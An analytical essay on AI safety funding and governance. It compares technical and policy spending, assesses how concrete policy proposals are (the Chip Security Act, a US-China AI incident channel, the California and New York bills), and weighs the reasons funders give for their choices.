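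In the July 2026 dataset, field-building is the largest category, at $326.1 million, and evaluations account for another $96.7 million. Together they make up 55 per cent of the itemised money. Field-building here covers more than training courses and fellowships. It includes the £100 million that the British government announced for the taskforce that became AISI. About $76 million of the evaluations money is government funding for institutes in Canada, Australia and the United States and for the EU AI Office.

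The author then groups field-building with governance and evaluations with technical safety. As a result, Britain's institute counts towards the governance side and Canada's towards the technical side. The EU AI Office also counts towards the technical side, although McAleese classed its 50 people as non-technical. The dataset's totals for each family therefore depend partly on these classification decisions.

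### Adding governments and companies

Government bodies account for about $339 million of the dataset's itemised money, or 44 per cent. The author concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That no longer holds, because Manifund counts $409 million in public grants from Coefficient for 2025 alone. Several of the government sums are also multi-year budgets rather than money already spent. Canada's, for instance, covers five years and Australia's four.

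Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so McAleese estimated it from staff numbers. He multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs. The total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm called Conjecture was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

The figure must be much higher now. McAleese assumed that each person at the three big companies cost $400,000 to $600,000 in total. At those rates, the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies in 2026 would cost between $149 million and $224 million a year. Pay has risen too, and Coefficient Giving writes that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety work at a big AI company.

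The next table shows how sensitive the ratio is to these choices. It starts with the dataset's split for 2023, then adds McAleese's $32 million for companies, all counted as technical work, and then AISI's annual budget of about £50 million, or $62.5 million at the dataset's exchange rate. The amounts aren't all from the same year, so the results aren't estimates of the true ratio.

| What the count includes | Technical | Governance | Technical dollars per governance dollar |
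|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in the dataset, 2023 | $24.6M | $18.4M | 1.3 |
| Also company safety teams | $56.6M | $18.4M | 3.1 |
| Also AISI, all as technical work | $119.1M | $18.4M | 6.5 |
| Also AISI, all as governance | $56.6M | $80.9M | 0.7 |
| Also AISI, divided like its staff in McAleese's 2025 count | $98.3M | $39.2M | 2.5 |

Dividing AISI's money in proportion to its staff seems the fairest of the three treatments, since two thirds of its people in McAleese's tables do technical work. Technical work then comes out well ahead, but mostly because of company money that no foundation controls. The first row is the relevant one for the complaint that funders shun policy, and the gap in that row is small.

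The company figure is also lopsided because it includes research staff but not policy staff. Companies also pay for policy teams, lobbying and election campaigns, and some of that money goes towards defeating the rules that governance groups want.

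## How concrete the published proposals are

Jason Green-Lowe complains mainly about what AI governance work produces, rather than how many people or how much money it has. He thinks most governance papers don't comment on any particular law, let alone supply the text of one. In 2025 he set out a scale for judging how concrete a paper is, and listed eleven ideas that he thought nobody had turned into usable proposals.

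### The distance scale

The scale counts the steps between a piece of work and a change in AI developers' incentives, which Green-Lowe considers the goal of AI governance. At zero steps, someone with power changes the incentives directly, for example when a legislature sets a penalty for reckless development. Judges and regulators also work at this level, and insurers and standards committees may too if companies have to follow their rules.

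Advocates are one step away. They try to get those people to act, for example by meeting officials or filing lawsuits. Drafters are two steps away, because an advocate has to take their text to somebody. Commentary is three steps away and includes criticism of an existing proposal and suggestions that other people might develop. Theorising is four steps away and covers forecasts, taxonomies and general discussions of policy questions.

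Each step in the chain of action depends on the one before it. On this view, a paper in favour of monitoring large computing clusters achieves nothing unless drafters, advocates and politicians all follow it up. Green-Lowe argues that most governance work is too far from the end of the chain, but doesn't insist on the exact number of steps.

He puts RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at least four steps away. The 73-page paper examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological weapons or geoengineering, and finds each at least possible, though AI would have to overcome large obstacles. It mostly recommends more research. It also suggests smaller nuclear stockpiles and better preparation for pandemics, but doesn't specify who should arrange them or how.

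*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, gets a similar rating. Only about 6 of its 55 pages suggest responses. One suggestion is legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI, but the paper doesn't specify a liability rule.

Both ratings seem fair as descriptions, because neither paper contains text that an official could adopt. They are less convincing as predictions of influence. In 2024, a year after the *Overview* came out, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. The paper may have contributed nothing to the bill, but people who write abstract papers can gain knowledge and standing that they later use for concrete work. A scale that rates each document separately doesn't measure this.

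It also gives no credit for agenda-setting, which means getting officials to treat something as a problem. Green-Lowe considers this defence of the RAND paper and replies that the paper was written for researchers rather than policymakers, and that anyone who wants security officials to worry about AI should write a paper for them explaining why. That's a good answer about one paper, but it doesn't show that abstract work in general fails to set agendas.

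The order of the levels is also debatable. Green-Lowe puts a survey of existing AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis two steps from action, beside draft bills, because it helps advocates sound well informed. A paper that finds a serious loophole in a pending bill would be three steps away, though it's hard to see why it should be further from action than the survey.

His own experience in Washington supports advocacy more than drafting, because at least five congressional offices needed the problem explained before they needed a bill. In December 2024, they were surprised to learn from him that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

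Green-Lowe chose his examples himself and gives no count of papers at each level, so his claim that most research is abstract is an experienced advocate's impression. Two readers could test it by rating the same random sample of papers and checking how often they agree. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* instead divides the field by purpose, into work that clarifies problems, maps options or makes proposals. By that standard, a paper that clarifies a problem can succeed without recommending anything.

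### What drafting adds

People drafting a bill have to make choices that a paper can leave open. When the Center for AI Policy showed its model bill to people in Washington, they often asked which department would run the proposed office. Green-Lowe's staff studied how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. They also talked to employees of NIST, the federal standards agency, and learned that it wasn't a regulator and didn't want to host enforcement work. They concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. A literature review would probably have missed NIST's reluctance, because academics seldom write about what an agency wants.

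A proposal can be concrete without being a bill. Green-Lowe praises *An Early Warning System for AI*, a white paper from the Federation of American Scientists, because it includes a budget, a staff estimate, a home for the new office and the steps its staff would follow. Congress's own lawyers could turn such a plan into legislation.

Compute monitoring shows how much an idea can change before it becomes a legal text. Under this proposal, governments would track the large chip clusters companies use to train AI, so that they know who is running the biggest training projects and can step in if one becomes dangerous. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how often inspectors would have to visit. Green-Lowe still wanted to know who would inspect, what the penalties would be and who would pay for the hardware changes.

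The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, comes closest to a concrete proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from that July with the changes marked, shows the kind of decisions that drafting the bill required.

| Question | Answer in the July 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Which chips does it cover? | Advanced chips in listed export-control classes; officials may limit it to chips sold for AI data centres |
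| Who is responsible? | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When must the rule start? | Within one year of enactment; the earlier text allowed 180 days |
| How can a company show where a chip is? | On-site audits, certification by a US company that controls the chips, signals exchanged with a trusted server, or another method that the Secretary accepts |
| What must a licence holder report? | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has reached another user or has suffered tampering |
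| Must a chip have a kill switch? | No |

The signal method works because a message takes time to travel. If a server in a known place gets a quick reply, the chip can't be very far away.

The Chip Security Act covers much less than the original idea of compute monitoring. It tracks chips that leave the United States, so a company could train a dangerous model in Texas without coming under it. The tracking shows officials where a chip is but not what it is computing. The July draft even seems to drop "workload verification" (checking what a chip is doing) from the methods that Commerce has to study.

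A public text also lets outsiders find mistakes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the "periodic" inspections in the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. Smugglers could move the evidence before a predictable visit, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, and the bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could make visits unpredictable on its own. Still, the objection is much more specific than any that could be made against the general idea of monitoring.

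Industry objected to the details too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that staff at Nvidia, an association member and the largest maker of AI chips, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't answer a request to confirm it.

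The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in December 2026 congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill wasn't yet law. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

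AI safety groups supported the bill. Green-Lowe's organisation endorsed it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. But the main motive in Congress was competition with China, and compute monitoring made progress once politicians could use part of it to pursue a goal they already had. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, promoted the bill as a defence against Chinese smuggling and a protection for American jobs.

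### The US-China incident channel

Green-Lowe's list also included a hotline for AI emergencies. In 2024, Lawfare and Brookings had published a call for one modelled on the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow. Green-Lowe asked who would staff it, what authority they would have, which incidents would qualify, and how the operators would recognise a deepfake or a rogue AI on the line. He knew of no detailed plan that covered these questions.

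In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

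On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

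This sequence doesn't fit well with Green-Lowe's theory that politicians are too busy to act on an idea nobody has worked out for them, because two presidents acted on one. But the questions he asked in May 2025 were still open eighteen months later, and the channel will be of little use until somebody answers them.

Lee and Hedlin also point out, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that governments can't pass on warnings they never receive from companies. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Some states have such laws, but the federal bills have stalled. A working channel therefore needs domestic reporting rules as well as an agreement between the two countries.

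The history of military hotlines is another reason to settle the details in advance. Beijing suspended its line with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two sides used it little even after they agreed to restore it in 2023. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication in early November 2026.

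Some people outside government already do practical work on this problem. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology, where all three work, also runs a project that Green-Lowe's list doesn't mention, CATALINK, which aims to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflicts.

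The Shenzhen meeting also touched on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. The remark does not define "involved" or "major", so generals could interpret either word very differently.

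### What happened to the eleven ideas

The table compares what Green-Lowe thought was missing in May 2025 with the position in December 2026.

| Idea | What was missing in May 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause: AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits | Wording for a company's charter or by-laws | No known clause. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 gave its non-profit foundation about a quarter of the company, which is a different arrangement |
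| Antitrust waiver, so competitors can agree on safety standards | A letter for the Justice Department to sign | No known letter |
| Strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless | Bills for all 50 states, and test cases in court | Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would apply product liability law to AI |
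| More visas for AI researchers | Who qualifies, for which visa, and which agency decides | Policy moved the other way: in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas |
| Compulsory insurance for AI developers | The minimum cover, deductibles and exclusions | A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025 to insure AI agents, but buying cover is voluntary |
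| Federal grants for safety research | A costed proposal to follow the $20 million set aside in 2023 | The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research on interpretability and control, without a budget |
| Crisis hotline | Staff, authority, and a definition of an incident | The US and China agreed to set up a channel, but have published no operating rules |
| Compute monitoring | Inspectors, penalties and funding | The Chip Security Act is close to passing, Eastland reports, but covers only exported chips |
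| Limits on autonomous weapons | Treaty text, or a rule for the US military | A spoken US-China commitment, according to AsiaOne |
| Industry standards | Company promises to follow NIST's guidance, and scorecards to check them | A White House accord that, as Lee and Hedlin note, doesn't require companies to report to regulators; California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they use recognised standards |
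| Access to models for outside researchers | Who gets access, how much, and under what restrictions | The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 asks developers to give independent evaluators free access |

Where there is no known draft, one may still exist, because drafts often circulate privately and some Washington groups avoid publicity. The backlog looks smaller than it did, since people have written at least part of a usable text on liability, compute monitoring, standards and access for researchers. The windfall clause and the antitrust waiver seem not to have advanced since Green-Lowe wrote about them.

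He was probably already wrong about autonomous weapons when he wrote that no country calling for a ban seemed to have written treaty text. A group including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines had submitted a draft protocol to the UN weapons convention in 2023. He had invited corrections, and a list made by one person will contain errors like this, but this one suggests that people who search mainly within the AI safety movement can miss work in other fields and wrongly report a gap.

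Most of the progress in the table also came from senators, White House staff, European officials and diplomats. Green-Lowe could therefore be right that AI safety organisations draft too little, even though people outside them drafted several of his ideas. But those people had their own aims, which can narrow an idea, as happened with the Chip Security Act.

### Should most ideas stay undrafted?

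One reader of Green-Lowe's list replied that a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts. The reader thought a few policies would probably do most of the good, while others would be impractical or harmful. It would then make sense to discard ideas at every stage, before anyone spends months on the details.

The reader judged ten of the eleven ideas, leaving out liability. Only the hotline, compute monitoring and the antitrust waiver seemed clearly good. The windfall clause seemed good but not urgent. The reader feared that more visas might help spies, that insurance might encourage companies to take more risks because somebody else would pay for the damage, and that voluntary standards would create a false sense of security. These were snap judgements from someone who doesn't work in policy, but they make it less alarming that several of the ideas made no progress.

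Green-Lowe accepted that people might propose five or ten ideas for every one they draft. But he argued that proposing an idea should be quick, so a field that spends most of its effort on general discussion is doing something wrong.

If proposing an idea takes one month and drafting it takes ten, a field that drafts one idea in ten would spend equal time on each activity. If drafting takes only two months, the same field should spend five times as long on proposals as on drafts. The field therefore needs fewer drafters when drafting is easier, but Green-Lowe's own statements leave it unclear how much work drafting takes. In this exchange he called it hard work compared with proposing an idea, but in the same post he encouraged researchers to try it because a helpful bill can be three pages long and a textbook costs $50.

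If drafting takes few resources, there is also less excuse for leaving a good idea undrafted. The reader asked whether any organisation specialised in turning general proposals into legislation, and Green-Lowe knew of none. Nobody in the field had the job of comparing the ideas, choosing a few and writing them up. Without such a process, an idea can fail because nobody looked at it closely rather than because it was weak.

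A member of the French think tank CeSIA suggested adding "red lines" to the list, meaning limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Companies had accepted the principle at a summit in Seoul, but the lines were still too vague for anyone to apply. The commenter also thought it might be more urgent to tell people about the risks than to promote one policy, because many more people agree about the risks than about the solutions.

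### The state bills

Green-Lowe warned in May 2025 that the movement was on course to achieve essentially no policy change. The strongest evidence against this is that AI safety groups had already helped write and fight for complete bills in state legislatures.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it or help a legislator promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it despite opposition from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it targeted models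 for their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included all three. Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, four months after Green-Lowe's warning. Large developers now have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

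On Green-Lowe's scale, the academics' report would count as commentary, three steps from action. Yet it probably helped a narrower bill become law after a year of determined advocacy had ended in a veto. Green-Lowe also lists arguments about computing thresholds as three steps away, but both California bills use such a threshold, 10²⁶ operations in training, to decide which models they cover, and somebody had to argue about that number before a drafter could use it.

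In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The agreed version puts a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Center for AI Policy had also faced the question of where in government to put such an office, in Washington. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

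These bills disprove the strongest version of the complaint, that the field produces only papers, but the field may still have too few drafters. Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both California bills, which suggests that the pool of people doing this work is small. That fits the census in which Green-Lowe found far fewer advocates than researchers.

### Scoring the rules that exist

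Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tested how concrete existing rules are by scoring 21 well-known instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included summit declarations, AI companies' safety policies and laws such as the EU AI Act. Each got 0 for a risk it didn't address, 1 for a risk it only mentioned, 2 if it contained specific provisions and 3 if it backed those provisions with enforcement. The average of the 609 scores was 0.64.

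Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories. Of the resulting scores, 58 per cent were 0 and only 2 per cent were 3. Almost all the 3s went to the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 for alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, but no voluntary policy got a 3 for any risk. Franklin concludes that further declarations and voluntary frameworks would add little, because there are too few means of monitoring companies and punishing violations. That supports both Green-Lowe's case for detailed proposals and the case for practical building.

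The average is not very informative, because few instruments try to cover all 29 risks. A law with strong, enforceable provisions on six of them and none on the other 23 would average 0.62, slightly below the overall figure. The average also gives a summit declaration the same weight as a statute, so another vague declaration would lower it without making anyone less safe. For each risk, the highest score among rules that bind the leading companies would be more useful.

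Franklin acknowledges that a well-drafted provision and a bad one can get the same score. Franklin chose the 21 instruments, partly for their prominence, and scored them by judgement, but published the reasoning and relevant excerpts so that others could check the scores. Governments and companies wrote many of these texts, so a low score is little evidence of how AI safety researchers spend their time. Weak enforcement could result from a shortage of drafters, but it could equally result from politicians rejecting a strong draft.

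In a larger project, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 governance documents by the risks, industries and other subjects they cover. They chose that model after comparing five models with six human reviewers, but the comparison used only six documents, which is weak evidence that the model classified the rest accurately.

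## What funders say about their choices

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, has been explaining his choices in public since 2020. His posts give several reasons for preferring research and training to advocacy. He may have had other reasons that he left out or didn't notice. But each stated reason implies something about where the money should have gone, and some of these implications can be checked against grant records and later events.

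### Doubt about which policies would help

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in late 2020, starts with a success from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a study of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. In 1991 Ash Carter, who co-wrote it, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed behind with three of their staff to draft a bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered this as an example of how much good technology policy can do. Besides the research, Carter did the kind of advocacy and drafting that Jason Green-Lowe thinks AI governance lacks.

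Muehlhauser was willing to fund all of that work, but he often couldn't tell whether a policy would do good or harm. He called this "sign uncertainty". For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger from AI, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics more cooperative by making people richer, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

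He showed the cost of this doubt with some arithmetic. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now add a 20 per cent chance that the grant does 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units

Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but the funder may have better uses for the money. Muehlhauser added that he had met this problem in both fields, but more often in governance than in technical alignment research. Of the reasons in his posts, this one is the most directly relevant to why a funder might treat the two fields differently.

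He therefore favoured research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, along with scholarships, career advice and training for officials. He also paid for some advocacy, but only for the few goals he had become confident in, such as making people aware of how hard it is to be sure an advanced AI system is safe.

The 37 grants Muehlhauser listed fit this account, since most went to universities, think tanks and other research groups. He judged that 22 had gone almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those dated from 2020. He also guessed that between 35 and 90 per cent of the 2017 grant to OpenAI had supported governance. The dataset of July 2026 counts all $30 million of that grant as technical, so its totals may understate governance funding.

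In 2021 he wrote a franker version for readers who already knew EA. His team had struggled for years to find enough good governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted. He estimated that only a few thousand people put the very long-run future first, as he did, and few of those had the right skills for AI governance. He could have funded more people with other motives if he had known which policy goals to back. But after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, he had found very little agreement, even about whether faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely. He advised readers to build credibility and experience that they could use when the most important decisions came.

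Muehlhauser wrote that several people had tried to clarify these goals and found it very hard. This surprised one reader, who had seen almost nobody take basic steps such as listing the plausible goals or working through scenarios. The doubt may have lasted partly because so few people worked on reducing it. But Muehlhauser also wrote that, in his own experience, years of research had not clearly improved matters, which weakens the case for answering the doubt with more research.

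### The policy list of 2023

If sign uncertainty guided the grants, drafting and advocacy should have received more money once Muehlhauser felt surer about particular policies. That happened in April 2023, when Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that much had changed and listed twelve measures he thought would probably reduce the risk. They included licences for developing the most powerful models, tracking of advanced chips, compulsory safety testing, reports of AI incidents, and an off-switch for large data centres.

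He gave these as personal opinions and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares. He warned that any of the measures might be harmful. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research, but he now weakly expected them to do harm because they might speed up AI.

As far as Muehlhauser, the person in charge of governance grants at the largest funder, knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve policy ideas on his list in enough detail for a government to adopt, although experts had started on most of them. He invited people who could develop or promote the ideas to get in touch. This was two years before Green-Lowe described the same drafting gap. At least four of the orphaned policies on Green-Lowe's list are also on Muehlhauser's: liability, an antitrust exemption, chip monitoring and public money for safety research.

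Open Philanthropy's call for governance proposals, open by November 2024, asked for policy ideas detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out. None of its six subject areas is advocacy, although an established advocacy group could apply for general support. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), posted that November, Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, with less going to promoting particular measures. He still gave uncertainty as the reason.

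The prediction therefore came only partly true. Open Philanthropy started to pay for advocacy on a larger scale. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* repeats a report that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group, had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its charitable and its lobbying work. Those grants imply that Open Philanthropy had no firm rule against advocacy. But the overall preference for research and talent continued after the 2023 list.

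People who are not funders share some of the doubt. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh finds near-term policy confusing apart from two recommendations, and says some attractive proposals fail when you trace their effects through a detailed scenario.

### Fear of lasting damage

A bad law can stay in force for decades, and a careless advocate can make officials less willing to meet anyone else from the field, whereas a bad research paper usually goes unread. Open Philanthropy's call asks applicants to identify what could go wrong with their projects. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller EA funder, told Green-Lowe he worried that Green-Lowe's group would trade the clarity and honesty of its message for influence.

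Muehlhauser's 2023 list provoked some of the hostility that funders fear. One critic thought his proposal for security features on chips amounted to a surveillance society and predicted that merely suggesting it would hurt EA's reputation.

California's experience counts against the strongest form of this fear. Supporters of SB 1047 may have lost some goodwill in the fight over the bill, but SB 53 still became law a year later. The fear would be more believable if someone could name an official who stopped meeting safety groups because of one group's behaviour, or a weak law that legislators used as an excuse to refuse a better one.

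Technical grants can backfire too. Muehlhauser warned in 2023 that loosely targeted public money for alignment research could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. One commenter wrote in 2026 that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

### Reputation and party politics

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and donors decided whether to fund them. In 2024, after readers pressed him, Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy's largest donor, Good Ventures, didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and denied that they excluded anything even slightly to the right. Because most people in AI policy lean left, he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and regularly recommended it to other donors. Millions of dollars were available,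 perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had turned up only a few groups he thought worth funding.

A critic in the same discussion replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced and that other donors turned down most of its recommendations, so founders had good reason to avoid working with the right. Muehlhauser said the 95 per cent figure was wrong, including for his own team, and the critic admitted knowing much less about that team. But the critic thought the funders' earlier choices had kept Muehlhauser from ever meeting most of the people who could do this work. A shortage of good conservative applicants doesn't prove that the money was easy to get, since people who expect a refusal may never start a group.

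*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a broader accusation by Habryka, of the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure. He believes that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka says, a project had to be good and also pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation.

Even if Habryka is right, his claim can't explain why Open Philanthropy already favoured research and training in 2020. Worries about controversial subjects also restricted research. Good Ventures at first had no plans to fund studies of whether digital minds deserve moral concern, although it later became open to them. A reluctance to fund conservative advocacy affects the balance between parties more than between advocates and researchers.

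A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's governance team in 2026, after two and a half years, wrote that donors' preferences sometimes prevent a grantmaker from funding good work. This had rarely been a problem for him, but he knew others who had found it a much bigger one. The best evidence would be a list of the grants that staff recommended and Good Ventures declined, showing whether anyone else funded them, but nobody seems to have published one.

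### Results that are hard to measure

Claire, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's movement-building team, wrote that she wanted to avoid favouring grants with impressive numbers or credentials. She wasn't writing about policy, but this bias could easily hurt advocates. A researcher can show a funder papers and citations, while an advocate's best result may be getting a sentence removed from a bill after a private meeting. The departing Coefficient grantmaker says many of the most impressive successes he knows about are too sensitive to describe.

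However, the programmes Open Philanthropy preferred are also hard to measure. A scholarship may take ten years to show results. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became the MATS training programme, whose first cohort had five fellows. A funder who insisted on measurable results probably wouldn't have made that grant.

Muehlhauser also wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including export controls on chips and companies' safety policies, came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. In the same post he called lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk and encouraged people to argue for their views in public, though he thought public argument was a small part of the work. He could see the value of work that leaves little public trace, so measurement was probably not his main obstacle.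 Difficulty of measurement would be a more plausible explanation if funders had refused advocates who had excellent private references but few public results.

### Too few grantmakers

Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a staff shortage, caused partly by trouble hiring, had held back technical grantmaking for a year or two. When his team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. His colleague Ajeya Cotra, who began making technical grants in November 2022, described herself as the only person there who mainly funded technical research.

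A shortage in both governance and technical research doesn't by itself explain why funders favour technical research. Either the shortage would have to be worse in governance, or policy proposals would have to take longer to judge. The second explanation seems plausible for advocacy, because a grantmaker has to talk to people in government to check an advocate's record but can read a paper alone. Funders could test this by publishing how many hours they spend on each kind of application.

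By 2026, funders' public writing was mainly about the shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. He says most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects.

The departing Coefficient grantmaker estimated the number of grantmakers at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide, a low-confidence guess that took him 20 minutes. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million of it. He had regularly seen proposals that plausibly deserved money get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to study them properly. Hiring was slow because experienced candidates were scarce and organisations are careful about whom they trust with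 so much money. He thought Coefficient had probably also made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

Coefficient paused its open call for governance proposals, partly so that staff could do more "active grantmaking". This means working out which organisation the field lacks and looking for someone to found it. A funder could use this approach to create the specialised drafting organisation that Green-Lowe couldn't find.

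A commenter who had sometimes advised SFF doubted that the staff shortage explained much. The commenter named five established groups that could absorb another $10 million, and asked why such easy decisions needed more staff. SFF's temporary advisers study applications for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other donors, some have only just received a grant, and some could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He expected his team's new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take far longer than judging applications.

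A manager at LTFF once named money and a lack of strategic direction as the fund's two biggest constraints, and said that staff time mattered much less than it had before. Both 2026 accounts also encourage readers to apply for grantmaking jobs, which gives their writers a reason to stress the staff shortage. Still, with plenty of staff, Coefficient would have had less reason to pause a call for proposals.

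### The backgrounds of grantmakers

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that the funders undervalue advocacy because most of their staff have done research and few have done politics. He examined public biographies and LinkedIn profiles at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He counted people as political experts if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one role persuading people to adopt a political position. He counted borderline cases as half an expert and people with about a year's experience as 15 per cent of one.

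| Background | People or posts | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The result is 3.8 researchers for each political expert, but this figure depends heavily on the weights. The ratio would fall to 2.2 if every borderline case counted as a full political expert and not as a researcher, and rise to 15 if only the clear cases counted. Research backgrounds outnumber political ones under all three weightings, so his broad finding is fairly robust.

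Some of his other choices make the figure less precise. He classed some recent graduates as researchers. The borderline group includes posts that Longview was still trying to fill. Where a fund didn't say who handled governance, he counted everyone who seemed to evaluate grants, so some of the researchers may judge only technical proposals.

It is much harder to show that these backgrounds caused the funding pattern. Green-Lowe thinks people naturally favour others from their own profession, and notes that a group with nearly four researchers for each political expert funds about three researchers for each advocate. But he had already found 3.6 researchers per advocate in the field as a whole. Funders who hired from that field without bias would have roughly the same mix, so the similar ratios can't show that one caused the other.

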